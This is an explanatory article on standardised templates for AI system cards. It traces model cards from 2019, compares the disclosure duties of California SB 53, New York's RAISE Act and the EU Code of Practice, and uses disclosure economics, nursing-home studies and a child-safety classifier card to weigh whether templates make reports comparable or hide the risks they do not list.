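# Standardised templates for AI system cards: what they make comparable and what they leave out

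## What system cards are and who decides what goes in them

A system card is a document that an AI company publishes when it releases a new model. It describes what the model can do, which dangers the company tested for, what the tests found and what safeguards the company built. OpenAI and Anthropic use the term "system card", Google uses "model card", and lawmakers refer to "transparency reports" or "model reports", but the purpose is much the same. The companies write these documents about their own products, and most readers cannot rerun the tests.

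Until recently each company also chose what to include, but that has begun to change. California has required a set of items since January 2026, New York has enacted nearly the same set, and the European Union has a longer one that most of the leading developers have agreed to follow. Each of these is a template, a fixed list of sections or questions that a developer's disclosure has to cover. A template can come from a law, a standards body, or developers' habit of copying earlier disclosures.

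### The model card of 2019

System cards grew out of the model card, a record of one or two pages that *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed for every released machine-learning model. Most of the team worked at Google, and they presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, so people usually date the model card to that year. They had in mind models that do one job, such as finding faces in photographs or flagging abusive comments. Commercial face-recognition systems had made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, and this came to light only after the people affected reported it.

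Mitchell and colleagues likened their cards to a precedent in medicine, the TRIPOD statement. TRIPOD is a reporting guideline, a checklist of what a study report must state. The best-known reporting guideline is CONSORT, which covers randomised clinical trials.

A model card has nine sections. The paper includes a worked example for a small model that detects smiles, which gives a fair idea of the scale they intended:

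| Section | What it covers | In the smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018 |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses it rules out | Fun applications such as cartoon smiles; unsuitable for detecting emotions |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings that may change performance | Gender and age tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting named as possibly relevant |
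| Metrics | Measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them | Four error rates, with confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Datasets behind the test results | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same for training, where the developer can share it | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Many more false detections of smiles among older men |
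| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them | Faces of public figures only |
| Caveats and recommendations | Concerns the other sections did not cover | No data on race or skin type |

Eight of these sections cover topics that could be specified in advance. The last, "Caveats and Recommendations", was left open for anything the others had missed. The paper suggested a few prompts for it, such as whether the results called for more testing and whether the test data left out a relevant group. In the smile detector's card, this section supplied information missing from the results, which gave error rates by age and gender only. Readers learn there that earlier work had linked skin type to uneven errors and that this test could not detect them.

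Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to adapt the nine sections, which they did not intend as a complete list. They argued that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They therefore wanted cards to be used alongside other tools, including third-party audits.

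*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google, Nvidia and Salesforce adopted the format for some of their public models. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, displays a "Model Card" for each model it hosts but does not check what the uploader wrote there. Bhat and colleagues found a substantial gap between the proposal and what developers filled in. Completeness, the share of a template's items that a document answers, is one useful measure of that gap, but a false or empty answer can still raise it.

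### From one model to a whole system

The format suited a smile detector better than it suits a chatbot. A general-purpose model has no short list of intended uses, and its behaviour in a product also depends on things outside the model, such as filters, the company's standing instructions and the tools it can use. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. The paper credits Meta with setting out an alternative called "System-Level Transparency", on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact, so a document about the model alone will miss part of it. OpenAI used the name "system card" for its documents on the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic later adopted the name for its Claude models.

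Companies use the name "system card" for different kinds of document. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat count 22 system cards from Meta, most of which explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose and rank what they see. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 has little in common with these. It covers the model's abilities and limits, safety tests from before and after release, and evaluations by outside groups such as METR and Apollo. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1, from the same month, reports the safety tests that the company's own risk policy requires. It also covers the dangers of letting the model operate a computer and of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the model. Microsoft publishes comparable material in its Transparency Notes. In debates about AI safety, "system card" means the OpenAI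 and Anthropic kind, a longer document in which a frontier developer (a company building the most capable models) reports capability tests, safety tests and safeguards when it releases a model.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues sort the contents of a system card into four groups: the system's purpose and the uses its developer rules out, the model and its data, the test results, and the known limitations and biases. A system card can include the older model card as one of its parts.

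Readers need to take the most care with the test results. The developer runs first-party evaluations itself, while someone independent of the developer runs third-party evaluations. Every score also depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and settings to draw out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Details like these largely determine comparability, meaning whether a reader can draw a valid conclusion from comparing two developers' results.

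### The developers' own frameworks

Much of what a card reports about safety follows from the developer's safety framework, a standing policy in which the company names the capabilities it regards as dangerous, sets thresholds for them and commits to certain steps if a model crosses one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. A company whose framework has a threshold for help with biological weapons will probably include a section on biology in its next card. It may still test for emotional dependence on chatbots if the framework doesn't cover it, but the policy gives it no reason to.

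Frameworks started as voluntary commitments. In 2025, California's legislators found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. In the findings that open the new law, the legislators wrote that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

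### California and New York

Governor Newsom signed that law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue is above $500 million.

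The items are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. With each new or substantially modified model, every covered developer must publish a transparency report that gives:

- its website,
- a way for people to contact it,
- the release date,
- the languages the model supports,
- the kinds of output it produces,
- its intended uses,
- any general restrictions or conditions on use.

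A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow its framework.

Most of the seven basic items fit on a line each. The summaries contain most of the substance, but the statute sets no minimum length for them, specifies no tests and fixes no format for scores. They cover assessments that the developer carries out under its own framework. The law lists ten topics for the framework, including thresholds, the use of third parties, the security of unreleased models and risks from the company's internal use of its models, but the developer decides what to write under each. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that an earlier draft of the bill prescribed no particular standards and only made developers explain what they do. That remains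 a fair description of the final text.

The statute limits the subject to "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that builds up across thousands of separate conversations, however large the total. Such harm is an example of an unlisted risk, one that no section of the template covers. The statute encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum but does not require it.

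A developer can also comply by publishing the required information inside a larger document, "including a system card or model card". This made the system card, until then a custom, a recognised way of meeting a legal duty. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it makes them in good faith and they are reasonable in the circumstances. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if it describes what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keeps the full text for five years.

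New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025 and an amended one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the original with California's wording, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. As of December 2026, the act is not yet in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives its effective date as January 1, 2027.

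Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports under the two laws as identical, which is very nearly right. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same seven items, four summaries, definition of catastrophic risk and rule about system cards as the California law. The wording on frameworks differs slightly, and a court may one day treat the difference as meaningful. A framework in California must describe how the developer "approaches" the ten topics, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

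The two states' laws differ more in what they require beyond the report itself. New York gives developers 72 hours to notify the state of a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that California's law protects whistleblowers and New York's does not, but that New York has a separate disclosure programme covering details such as a developer's ownership.

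### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice spells out how to meet them. Companies sign the code to demonstrate compliance, though adhering to it does not prove that they have complied. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta declined, citing legal uncertainties. The duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

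Signatories must write two documents. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* applies to general-purpose models broadly and, according to The Decoder, covers how the provider made the model: its architecture, design, training methods, data sources and energy consumption. The form has columns showing whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that want to build the model into their own products, but no column for the public. The companies receive their items without having to ask, while the authorities receive theirs only on request.

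The Safety and Security Model Report is closer to a system card, and much more demanding than anything in the American laws. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable models) have to write one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires them to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins they built in, and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must supply all evaluation results relevant to those risks and explain how they ran and scored each test, how they elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human performance. They must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. They must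 also provide any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why no outside evaluator took part. Another measure, which GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* discusses, requires providers to describe how they intend the model to behave, including the topics on which it should refuse instructions.

The code also has something like the old ninth section. Every provider must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Each must also compile its own list of further risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, drawing on examples that include privacy, public mental health and the concentration of power, and report how it searched for them. This is stronger than a blank space at the end of a form,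 because the provider has to show that it looked. But the provider also decides which of the risks on its list count as systemic.

The provider sends the full report to the AI Office, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. It has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information first.

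| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from January 1, 2027 | Voluntary code; AI Office can enforce the underlying law |
| Main reader | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Risk assessments and results | Summaries | Summaries | Full results and methods |
| Outside evaluators | Extent of their involvement | Extent of their involvement | Their available reports, or reasons for having none |
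| Argument that the risk is acceptable | No separate item | No separate item | Detailed, with conditions under which it fails |
| Sample outputs | None | None | At least five per relevant evaluation |
| Redactions | Allowed, with an explanation | Allowed, with an explanation | Only under national security law |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

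The three overlap on only a few items. All call for the developer to report which severe risks it assessed, what it found, what part outsiders played, and what it did about the risks.

### One document, several readers

A company that operates in all three places has good reason to write this core once. One report can already satisfy both California and New York. The EU code would even allow a provider to submit its Model Report as a public link, so a single published document could in principle satisfy all three. Few companies are likely to do this, because the report must also describe their security measures and their development plans for the next six months. They are more likely to write one master text, submit the full version to the EU, and publish a shorter version with the few administrative items that the American laws add.

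METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has already released into the public domain a ready-made safety framework that follows the EU code and includes a part on the contents of model reports. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would go further and set a minimum list of machine-readable fields for every developer. Their "Hazard-Aware System Card" would also keep a running record of the safety flaws a developer has fixed, each with its own identifier, much as the software industry numbers security holes. Shared source texts would push cards towards convergence, meaning increasingly similar sections, tests and wording, as do the scorecards that outside groups use to grade developers.

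Readers want different things from system cards. Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a wide audience, including engineers, buyers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek redress. A business choosing between two models needs comparable results and an honest list of weaknesses. Outside researchers need enough detail about the methods to repeat a test or find fault with it. Regulators need to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and they increasingly have their own channels, such as the EU's unredacted reports and the confidential summaries that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* receives about risks from models that large developers use internally. The people affected by a model have no such channel and depend on the public card. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024 (2024)* records a concern that even the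 original model card served practitioners and regulators better than it served affected people.

The argument over templates comes from these competing needs. California's legislators called for standardised reporting. Supporters of this approach say a common template helps readers compare models and notice when a developer has left something out. Critics reply that templates hide things, because a developer can fill the expected sections with boilerplate that would fit another model's card just as well, and not mention any risk the template omits. Others think the format matters less than whether someone outside the company checks what it wrote, a doubt similar to the one Mitchell and colleagues raised at the start.

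## The case for a common template

A common template helps readers, and it also tells the people who write the cards what to include. But much of the argument for templates depends on what readers can learn from omissions, and economists have a theory of when an omission reveals what a company would rather hide.

### Comparing one model with another

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that advises the president on communications policy, published *AI System Disclosures* in March 2024. The paper argues that disclosure makes companies more accountable when they follow a standard and report regularly than when they choose what to disclose.

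The agency's evidence was a handful of documents that developers had published with their language models in 2023. Meta broke down the training data for its first LLaMA model by source, with 67% from a collection of web pages called CCNet and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. Four months later, Meta disclosed only that Llama 2 was trained on a new mix of publicly available data, with none from Meta's own products. Google's card for PaLM 2, the model behind its Bard chatbot, covered intended uses and known limitations but gave little detail on training data, and Google released no such document for Bard itself. OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware or training method. BigScience, a research project, published a concise card for its model BLOOMZ with a detailed account of the data.

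Readers could not compare these five models on training data. NTIA acknowledged that real differences between the systems might justify some of the variation, but readers had no way to check. If a card describes the architecture at length but omits the training data, the reason could be the nature of the system or a decision by executives. The agency wrote that it was hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". The EU's documentation form now covers training data, but it isn't meant for the public.

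Many of the companies and groups that commented agreed with the agency. The accounting firm PwC called the lack of a standard reporting framework "one of the greatest barriers to AI accountability". The Centre for Information Policy Leadership warned that without clear standards, developers would leave out key information. Several others wanted the government to help write the standards.

For ordinary readers, the agency had in mind something like the nutrition label on food, which gives a few important facts in the same form on every packet. Researchers and regulators would get more detailed versions. It also suggested that the government could make disclosures easier to find, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does with company filings. Food labels are easier to compare, though, because AI test scores don't yet have units as settled as grams.

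### Writing to a deadline

A template may also help the people who write the cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The team included researchers from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute GovAI, and consulted 23 outside experts, some of them at frontier AI companies.

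Developers base important claims about how dangerous a model is on these tests, but they often omit basic facts about how they ran them. A developer may report that a model scored "above human average" without saying which humans. McCaslin and colleagues attribute some of these omissions to intense time pressure, because companies produce the reports on commercial schedules and several in-house teams and outside evaluators may contribute to one report. A list of what to include, with a good example of each item, removes some of the guesswork, and many items need only a few sentences. The team hopes its template might even save developers time.

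The same list should help readers see what is missing, so McCaslin and colleagues give credit only for information in the report itself. A developer that uses a published test but leaves the human scores in the original paper does not meet the standard, because readers should not have to assemble the evidence from several places. The team cites CONSORT, the checklist for reporting clinical trials, as a precedent.

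They knew that companies can tick boxes without telling anyone much, so they avoided vague prompts, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, and asked instead about particulars, such as the experience of the people who wrote the questions. They also limited the standard's scope. A developer can satisfy every item with a badly designed test, provided the report gives readers enough information to recognise the flaws.

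### Why silence can count as bad news

An empty section is informative only if readers had reason to expect an answer there. Since 1981, economists have studied what people can infer from omissions, mostly with companies and investors in mind. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman who shows a customer a chart in which one furnace is cheaper over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the customer should wonder which comparisons the salesman left out.

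In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if customers wonder why a seller is silent, and know that the seller has the information, the seller ends up revealing nearly everything. To apply this to AI, suppose every developer runs the same safety test, and the results are spread evenly from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). A developer can publish its result or withhold it but can't alter it, and wants readers to think as well of its model as possible.

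If readers assume that a silent developer is average, they rate it at 0.5. Every developer with a result above 0.5 will then publish. The remaining silent developers have results between 0 and 0.5, so readers lower their estimate to the new average, 0.25. Developers above 0.25 now do better by publishing, which lowers the silent group's average to 0.125. This continues until every developer with a result above 0 has a reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. It doesn't have to happen in rounds, because readers can think it through in advance. As *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains, readers assume the worst of anyone who conceals a result, so no one gains by concealing one.

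In this ideal case nobody has to make developers disclose anything. But it depends on readers knowing that each developer has a result.

### When a bad result can hide

In 1985, Ronald Dye asked what happens when investors don't know whether a company's managers have information to disclose. Jung and Kwon took the question further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). When managers disclose nothing, investors can't tell whether the managers have no information or have bad news, so only some managers with information disclose it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) points out that a company with no evidence can't prove that it has none. Companies with bad news can therefore pass for companies with no news.

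Suppose there are 100 developers, half of which have run the test, and readers can't tell which half. Readers begin by rating silent developers at 0.5, so the 25 with results above 0.5 publish. Of the 75 that stay silent, the 50 untested developers average 0.5 and the 25 withholding results average 0.25. Together they average about 0.42, and readers lower their rating to match. The few developers with results between 0.42 and 0.5 then publish too. The rating soon settles at 0.41, because the untested developers keep the average up. Any developer with a result below that can stay silent and be rated better than its result.

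The stopping point can be calculated for any mixture of developers. Let p be the chance that a developer has a result, and let x be the result below which it stays silent. At the stopping point, the average of the silent group is exactly x. The developers with no result pull the average up, since their models average ½, and the developers hiding a result pull it down, since theirs average x/2. The two pulls balance when

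(1 − p)(½ − x) = p · x · (x/2)

This is the simplest case of an equation from Jung and Kwon that Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate in a general form. Its solution is

x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Situation | Chance that a developer has a result (p) | Developers stay silent below (x) | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A template item that nearly everyone tests | 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
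| A test that half of developers run | 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| A risk that no template lists | 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |

The values of p are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for system cards. The value of x is also the rating that readers give a silent developer. When p is 0.9, a developer with a result of 0.3 would publish it, because readers would rate it at only 0.24 if it stayed silent. When p is 0.5, the same developer would stay silent, because readers would then rate it at 0.41. When p is 0.1, readers rate a silent developer only about 0.01 below the 0.5 they would give a model that nobody had tested.

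With 1,000 developers, readers would see 684 results when p is 0.9, and 216 would stay hidden. When p is 0.1, they would see only 51 results, 49 would stay hidden, and the other 900 developers would never have run the test. More results stay hidden in the first case only because many more developers ran the test. On these figures, much of a template's benefit comes from getting developers to run tests.

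A template could raise p by giving developers a reason to test for a risk and by leading readers to expect a result. It could also require developers to either report a result or write "not tested". This would avoid Dye's problem wherever the law forbids false statements, as California's does for catastrophic risk, because a developer that wanted to hide a bad result would have to lie about it instead of leaving the subject out. Readers could then better distinguish obfuscation from unknowns, as NTIA wanted.

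### Where system cards differ from the theory

In the theory, developers can withhold a result but can't falsify it. Readers of system cards usually can't check the figures, and a developer can influence a result without lying about it. It can elicit the model's capabilities poorly, or it can report only the scores of a model with its safeguards switched on, a practice that McCaslin and colleagues mention. Those scores make the model look less dangerous than it would be once someone found a way around the safeguards. A developer that did either could fill in the section promptly and truthfully and still mislead readers.

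Readers also have to notice a gap and think less of the developer for it. Mary Jo White, then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, complained in 2013 that the growing volume of company disclosures made it hard for investors to find what mattered. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) quote her remark in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* and model investors who take in disclosures imperfectly. They find that companies may disclose more, because one with mediocre news might be mistaken for a better one. But the investors in their model always notice when a company has published nothing. Someone skimming a long system card may not notice that it has no section on, say, emotional dependence, and then won't think less of the developer for the omission. A fixed list of headings should help, since a reader, or a group that grades cards, can go down the list and look for gaps.

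Publishing also has costs, which the simple version of the theory ignores. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the standard finding that, when publishing is costly, companies with results below some threshold stay silent even if everyone knows they have results. In the example above, suppose all developers have a result and publishing costs each of them 0.1 on the same scale. Developers with results below 0.2 would stay silent. A developer at exactly 0.2 would get 0.1 from publishing, after the cost, and the same 0.1 from staying silent, because that is the silent group's average.

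Disclosure can reveal an AI developer's trade secrets and, in biology, test details that could help someone build a weapon. Because these are legitimate reasons to withhold information, they are also convenient excuses. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Readers would at least know that someone outside the company had seen the material.

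In Dye's version, chance determines whether a developer has a result, but real developers choose which tests to run. A company that expects a bad result may prefer not to run the test, especially if that result would oblige it to add expensive safeguards under its own safety framework. A template that covers only the results of tests already run does not prevent this.

Finally, Grossman and Milgrom assumed that the company always wants to push its audience's opinion in the same direction, but an AI developer may not. A high score on a biology test might attract a pharmaceutical company and alarm a regulator, and both will read the same card. The developer may want to publish the score or hide it, depending on which reader it has in mind, so readers can't be sure what a missing score means.

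### A model card for a child-safety classifier

One recent card shows how standard measurements can help users. It describes a classifier with a single task, estimating whether an image shows child sexual abuse, so it is closer to the original model card than to a frontier system card. Platforms use such classifiers to find abuse images that no one has identified before.

Until November 2026, no maker of a classifier for detecting child abuse images had published a model card for it. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) called for standard templates in the field in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. They explained that some makers train a classifier on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age. The second method can miss images in which the child's face isn't visible. Safety engineers choosing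 a tool typically couldn't find out which method it used or how often it failed. As a result, teams set alarm thresholds wrongly, assigned human reviewers to the wrong places, or gave up on the tools.

According to the theory of unravelling, the maker of the best classifier should have published its figures, and suspicion should then have pushed the others to follow. François and colleagues blame the lack of published figures on the market, which has fewer than five commercial products for finding new images, few buyers and high switching costs. They also describe a "tragedy of first movers", in which no company wants to publish imperfect figures while it has no competitors' figures to set beside them. When no company publishes, withholding figures does not make any one of them stand out.

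ROOST, an organisation that builds free safety software, tried to use a template to make missing answers more noticeable. Its tool for reviewing flagged images, Coop, displays a model card by default for every outside product that connects to it. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that Coop does so even if fields are empty. ROOST does not claim that showing blank fields led anyone to fill them in.

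OpenAI (2026) published the first card for a classifier of this kind on November 16. It covers the training data, intended uses, known limitations and test results, which are broken down by age, race and sex. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images that the test data labelled as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It missed these images two and a half to four times as often. An overall average could easily have hidden this gap. A platform that knows about it can send more images to human reviewers or add another detection tool.

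OpenAI also reports weaker results for images of the youngest children and acknowledges that it has not tested the classifier on video. An explicit "not tested" entry of this kind lets readers distinguish a test that was never run from a result that was withheld. The card also warns users that precision, the share of flagged images that really do show abuse, can be very different on a live platform than in a test. Abuse images are rare in ordinary traffic, so false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows abuse, and a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags one ordinary image in 1,000. It would raise about eleven false alarms for every correct one. A platform needs to know this before it decides how many reviewers to hire.

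At least two of the five people who praised the card in the assessment had a stake in it. Margaret Mitchell led the original model card proposal, and Camille François is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the launch. The assessment appeared eight days after the card, too soon to show that any platform had caught more abuse because of it. They argue that users now have information they need and previously lacked, and the figures support this.

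The card is less useful to a buyer choosing between products. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that no one can tell whether other makers' classifiers do better or worse on images of Black children, because those makers publish nothing similar. Even if they did, each might use different test images, so OpenAI's card also calls for shared, independent tests of all such classifiers.

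## The case that templates hide the risks they do not list

A template can improve the reporting of everything it lists and still leave readers worse informed overall. Critics argue that the list can draw attention away from the risks it omits. If a template has no heading for emotional dependence on chatbots, developers may move staff away from that risk, and readers who see every heading filled in may stop wondering what else could go wrong. Without these effects, the omission would leave readers no worse informed about a risk that developers would never have reported anyway. Most of the evidence comes from older fields, such as nursing homes, aviation and company reporting.

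### Effort moves to what the report covers

Employers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem. A worker has several tasks, the employer can measure only some of them, and effort on one task makes effort on the others harder. A bonus for the measured task then draws effort away from the rest. An employer who cares about all the tasks may do better to pay a fixed wage, even if one task can be measured well and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus.

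The same reasoning works when the reward is a good reputation. Suppose a developer puts effort L into the risks that a template lists and effort U into the risks it omits. Each unit of effort brings the developer a gain, w₁ for listed risks and w₂ for unlisted ones, and the total cost is

½L² + ½U² + kLU

Here k measures how far the two kinds of work compete for the same people and time. The developer adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, which gives

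L = (w₁ − k·w₂) / (1 − k²)  and  U = (w₂ − k·w₁) / (1 − k²)

Before the template, both gains are 1. The template draws attention to the listed risks and raises w₁ to 1.5.

| How the two kinds of work relate | k | Effort on listed risks | Effort on unlisted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete for staff and time | 0.5 | 0.67, rising to 1.33 | 0.67, falling to 0.33 |
| They are independent | 0 | 1.00, rising to 1.50 | 1.00, unchanged |
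| They help each other | −0.5 | 2.00, rising to 2.67 | 2.00, rising to 2.33 |

The figures are illustrative, and only the change within each row matters. In the first row, the developer's total safety effort rises by a quarter while its work on unlisted risks halves, so it could truthfully announce that it was doing more for safety. The last row describes a developer that uses the same people and tools for different tests, so a team testing whether a model helps with biological weapons also notices other problems.

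Hong, Hossain and colleagues found the first pattern in a field experiment, reported in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, that gave Chinese factory workers a bonus for each piece they made. Across 126 workers and more than 2,200 data points, quantity rose but quality, which the bonus did not reward, fell.

Nursing homes are a closer match for system cards because their incentive came from publishing results. In April 2002 the US agency that runs Medicare launched the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, which published comparable quality scores for every home, first in six pilot states and then nationwide. One score was the percentage of residents who needed help with daily activities. The scores covered only some aspects of care, although inspectors still checked about 190 aspects.

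*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that when nursing homes' quality scores were published, quality improved on the aspects the scores covered and deteriorated on the others. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so they seem to have shifted effort to the scored aspects rather than reduced it. They had a reason to do this because demand for places became sensitive to the published scores.

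Lu's companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure*, uses data on 5,434 nursing homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002, when the policy had reached the pilot states but not the others. Lu combined three comparisons: before and after the policy, pilot states against the rest, and reported aspects of care against unreported ones. The third is important because a general improvement or decline in a state's nursing homes would affect both reported and unreported care.

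Lu also found that nonprofit homes responded as strongly as commercial ones, even though they don't exist to make money for owners. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on the unreported aspects. An AI developer's sense of mission may therefore do little to stop it from neglecting risks that a template doesn't list.

Families who made the effort could see the decline in the inspection results for the unreported aspects, but the new scores were much easier to compare. Lu could detect the shift only because inspectors kept recording those results. Outsiders have no comparable record of how AI models perform on risks that their developers don't report, so a similar shift could happen without anyone being able to show it.

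The nursing-home evidence against templates is not settled. Lu warns against concluding that overall quality fell, because the published aspects might be the ones that matter most to residents' health, in which case the homes were right to concentrate on them. *Does Information Matter*, which also compared pilot states with others but used data from 1999 to 2005, found that the scores generally had no relation to quality or demand. Only homes facing more competition improved more than the rest. If so, most homes barely reacted, which is hard to reconcile with a large shift of effort to the published aspects.

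Nursing homes can also concentrate their effort around inspections. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a 2025 working paper, found that homes respond strongly to an inspection on several core aspects of care and that nearly all of the response disappears as soon as the inspection ends. The inspection ratings still predicted which homes were better, though they were probably a poor measure of how good any home was on an ordinary day. A system card that a developer writes once, at release, could have the same strength and weakness.

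### Readers underrate what a list leaves out

Even if a developer keeps working on risks that a template doesn't list, readers could still be misled about how much danger remains. Psychologists tested something similar in the 1970s with a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. The failure in their diagram was a car that won't start. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein first published the experiment in 1978 and describe it again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

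The full diagram had six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine and mischief, such as vandalism. A seventh category covered "all other problems". The psychologists asked students to imagine 100 delays from cars that wouldn't start and to divide them among the categories. Some students saw the full diagram, while others saw one with three of the six branches missing.

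The 93 students who saw the full diagram attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8% to "other". A second group saw a diagram without those three branches, so they should have assigned those failures to "other", bringing it to 46.8%. They gave it only 14%, and attributed 43% of failures to the battery, compared with 26% in the first group.

| Who saw the shorter diagram | Missing branches | "Other" should have been | "Other" was | Share of the missing failures that moved to "other" |
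|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and 13 other mechanics supplied the figures for the full diagram. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The mechanics look better in the last column of the table, but the comparison is rough because there were so few of them.

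The instructions in the car experiment told everyone that the diagram's branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities. The 2019 model card ended with an open section for the same reason, and a modern template might add a box for "any other risks". The experiment suggests that an open category and a warning do little to make readers consider what a short list omits. In a second study, Slovic and colleagues repeated the result and found that people who saw the shorter diagram also thought cars were less likely to fail at all. If that carried over to system cards, a reader of a short list would underestimate the total risk as well as the risks missing from the list.

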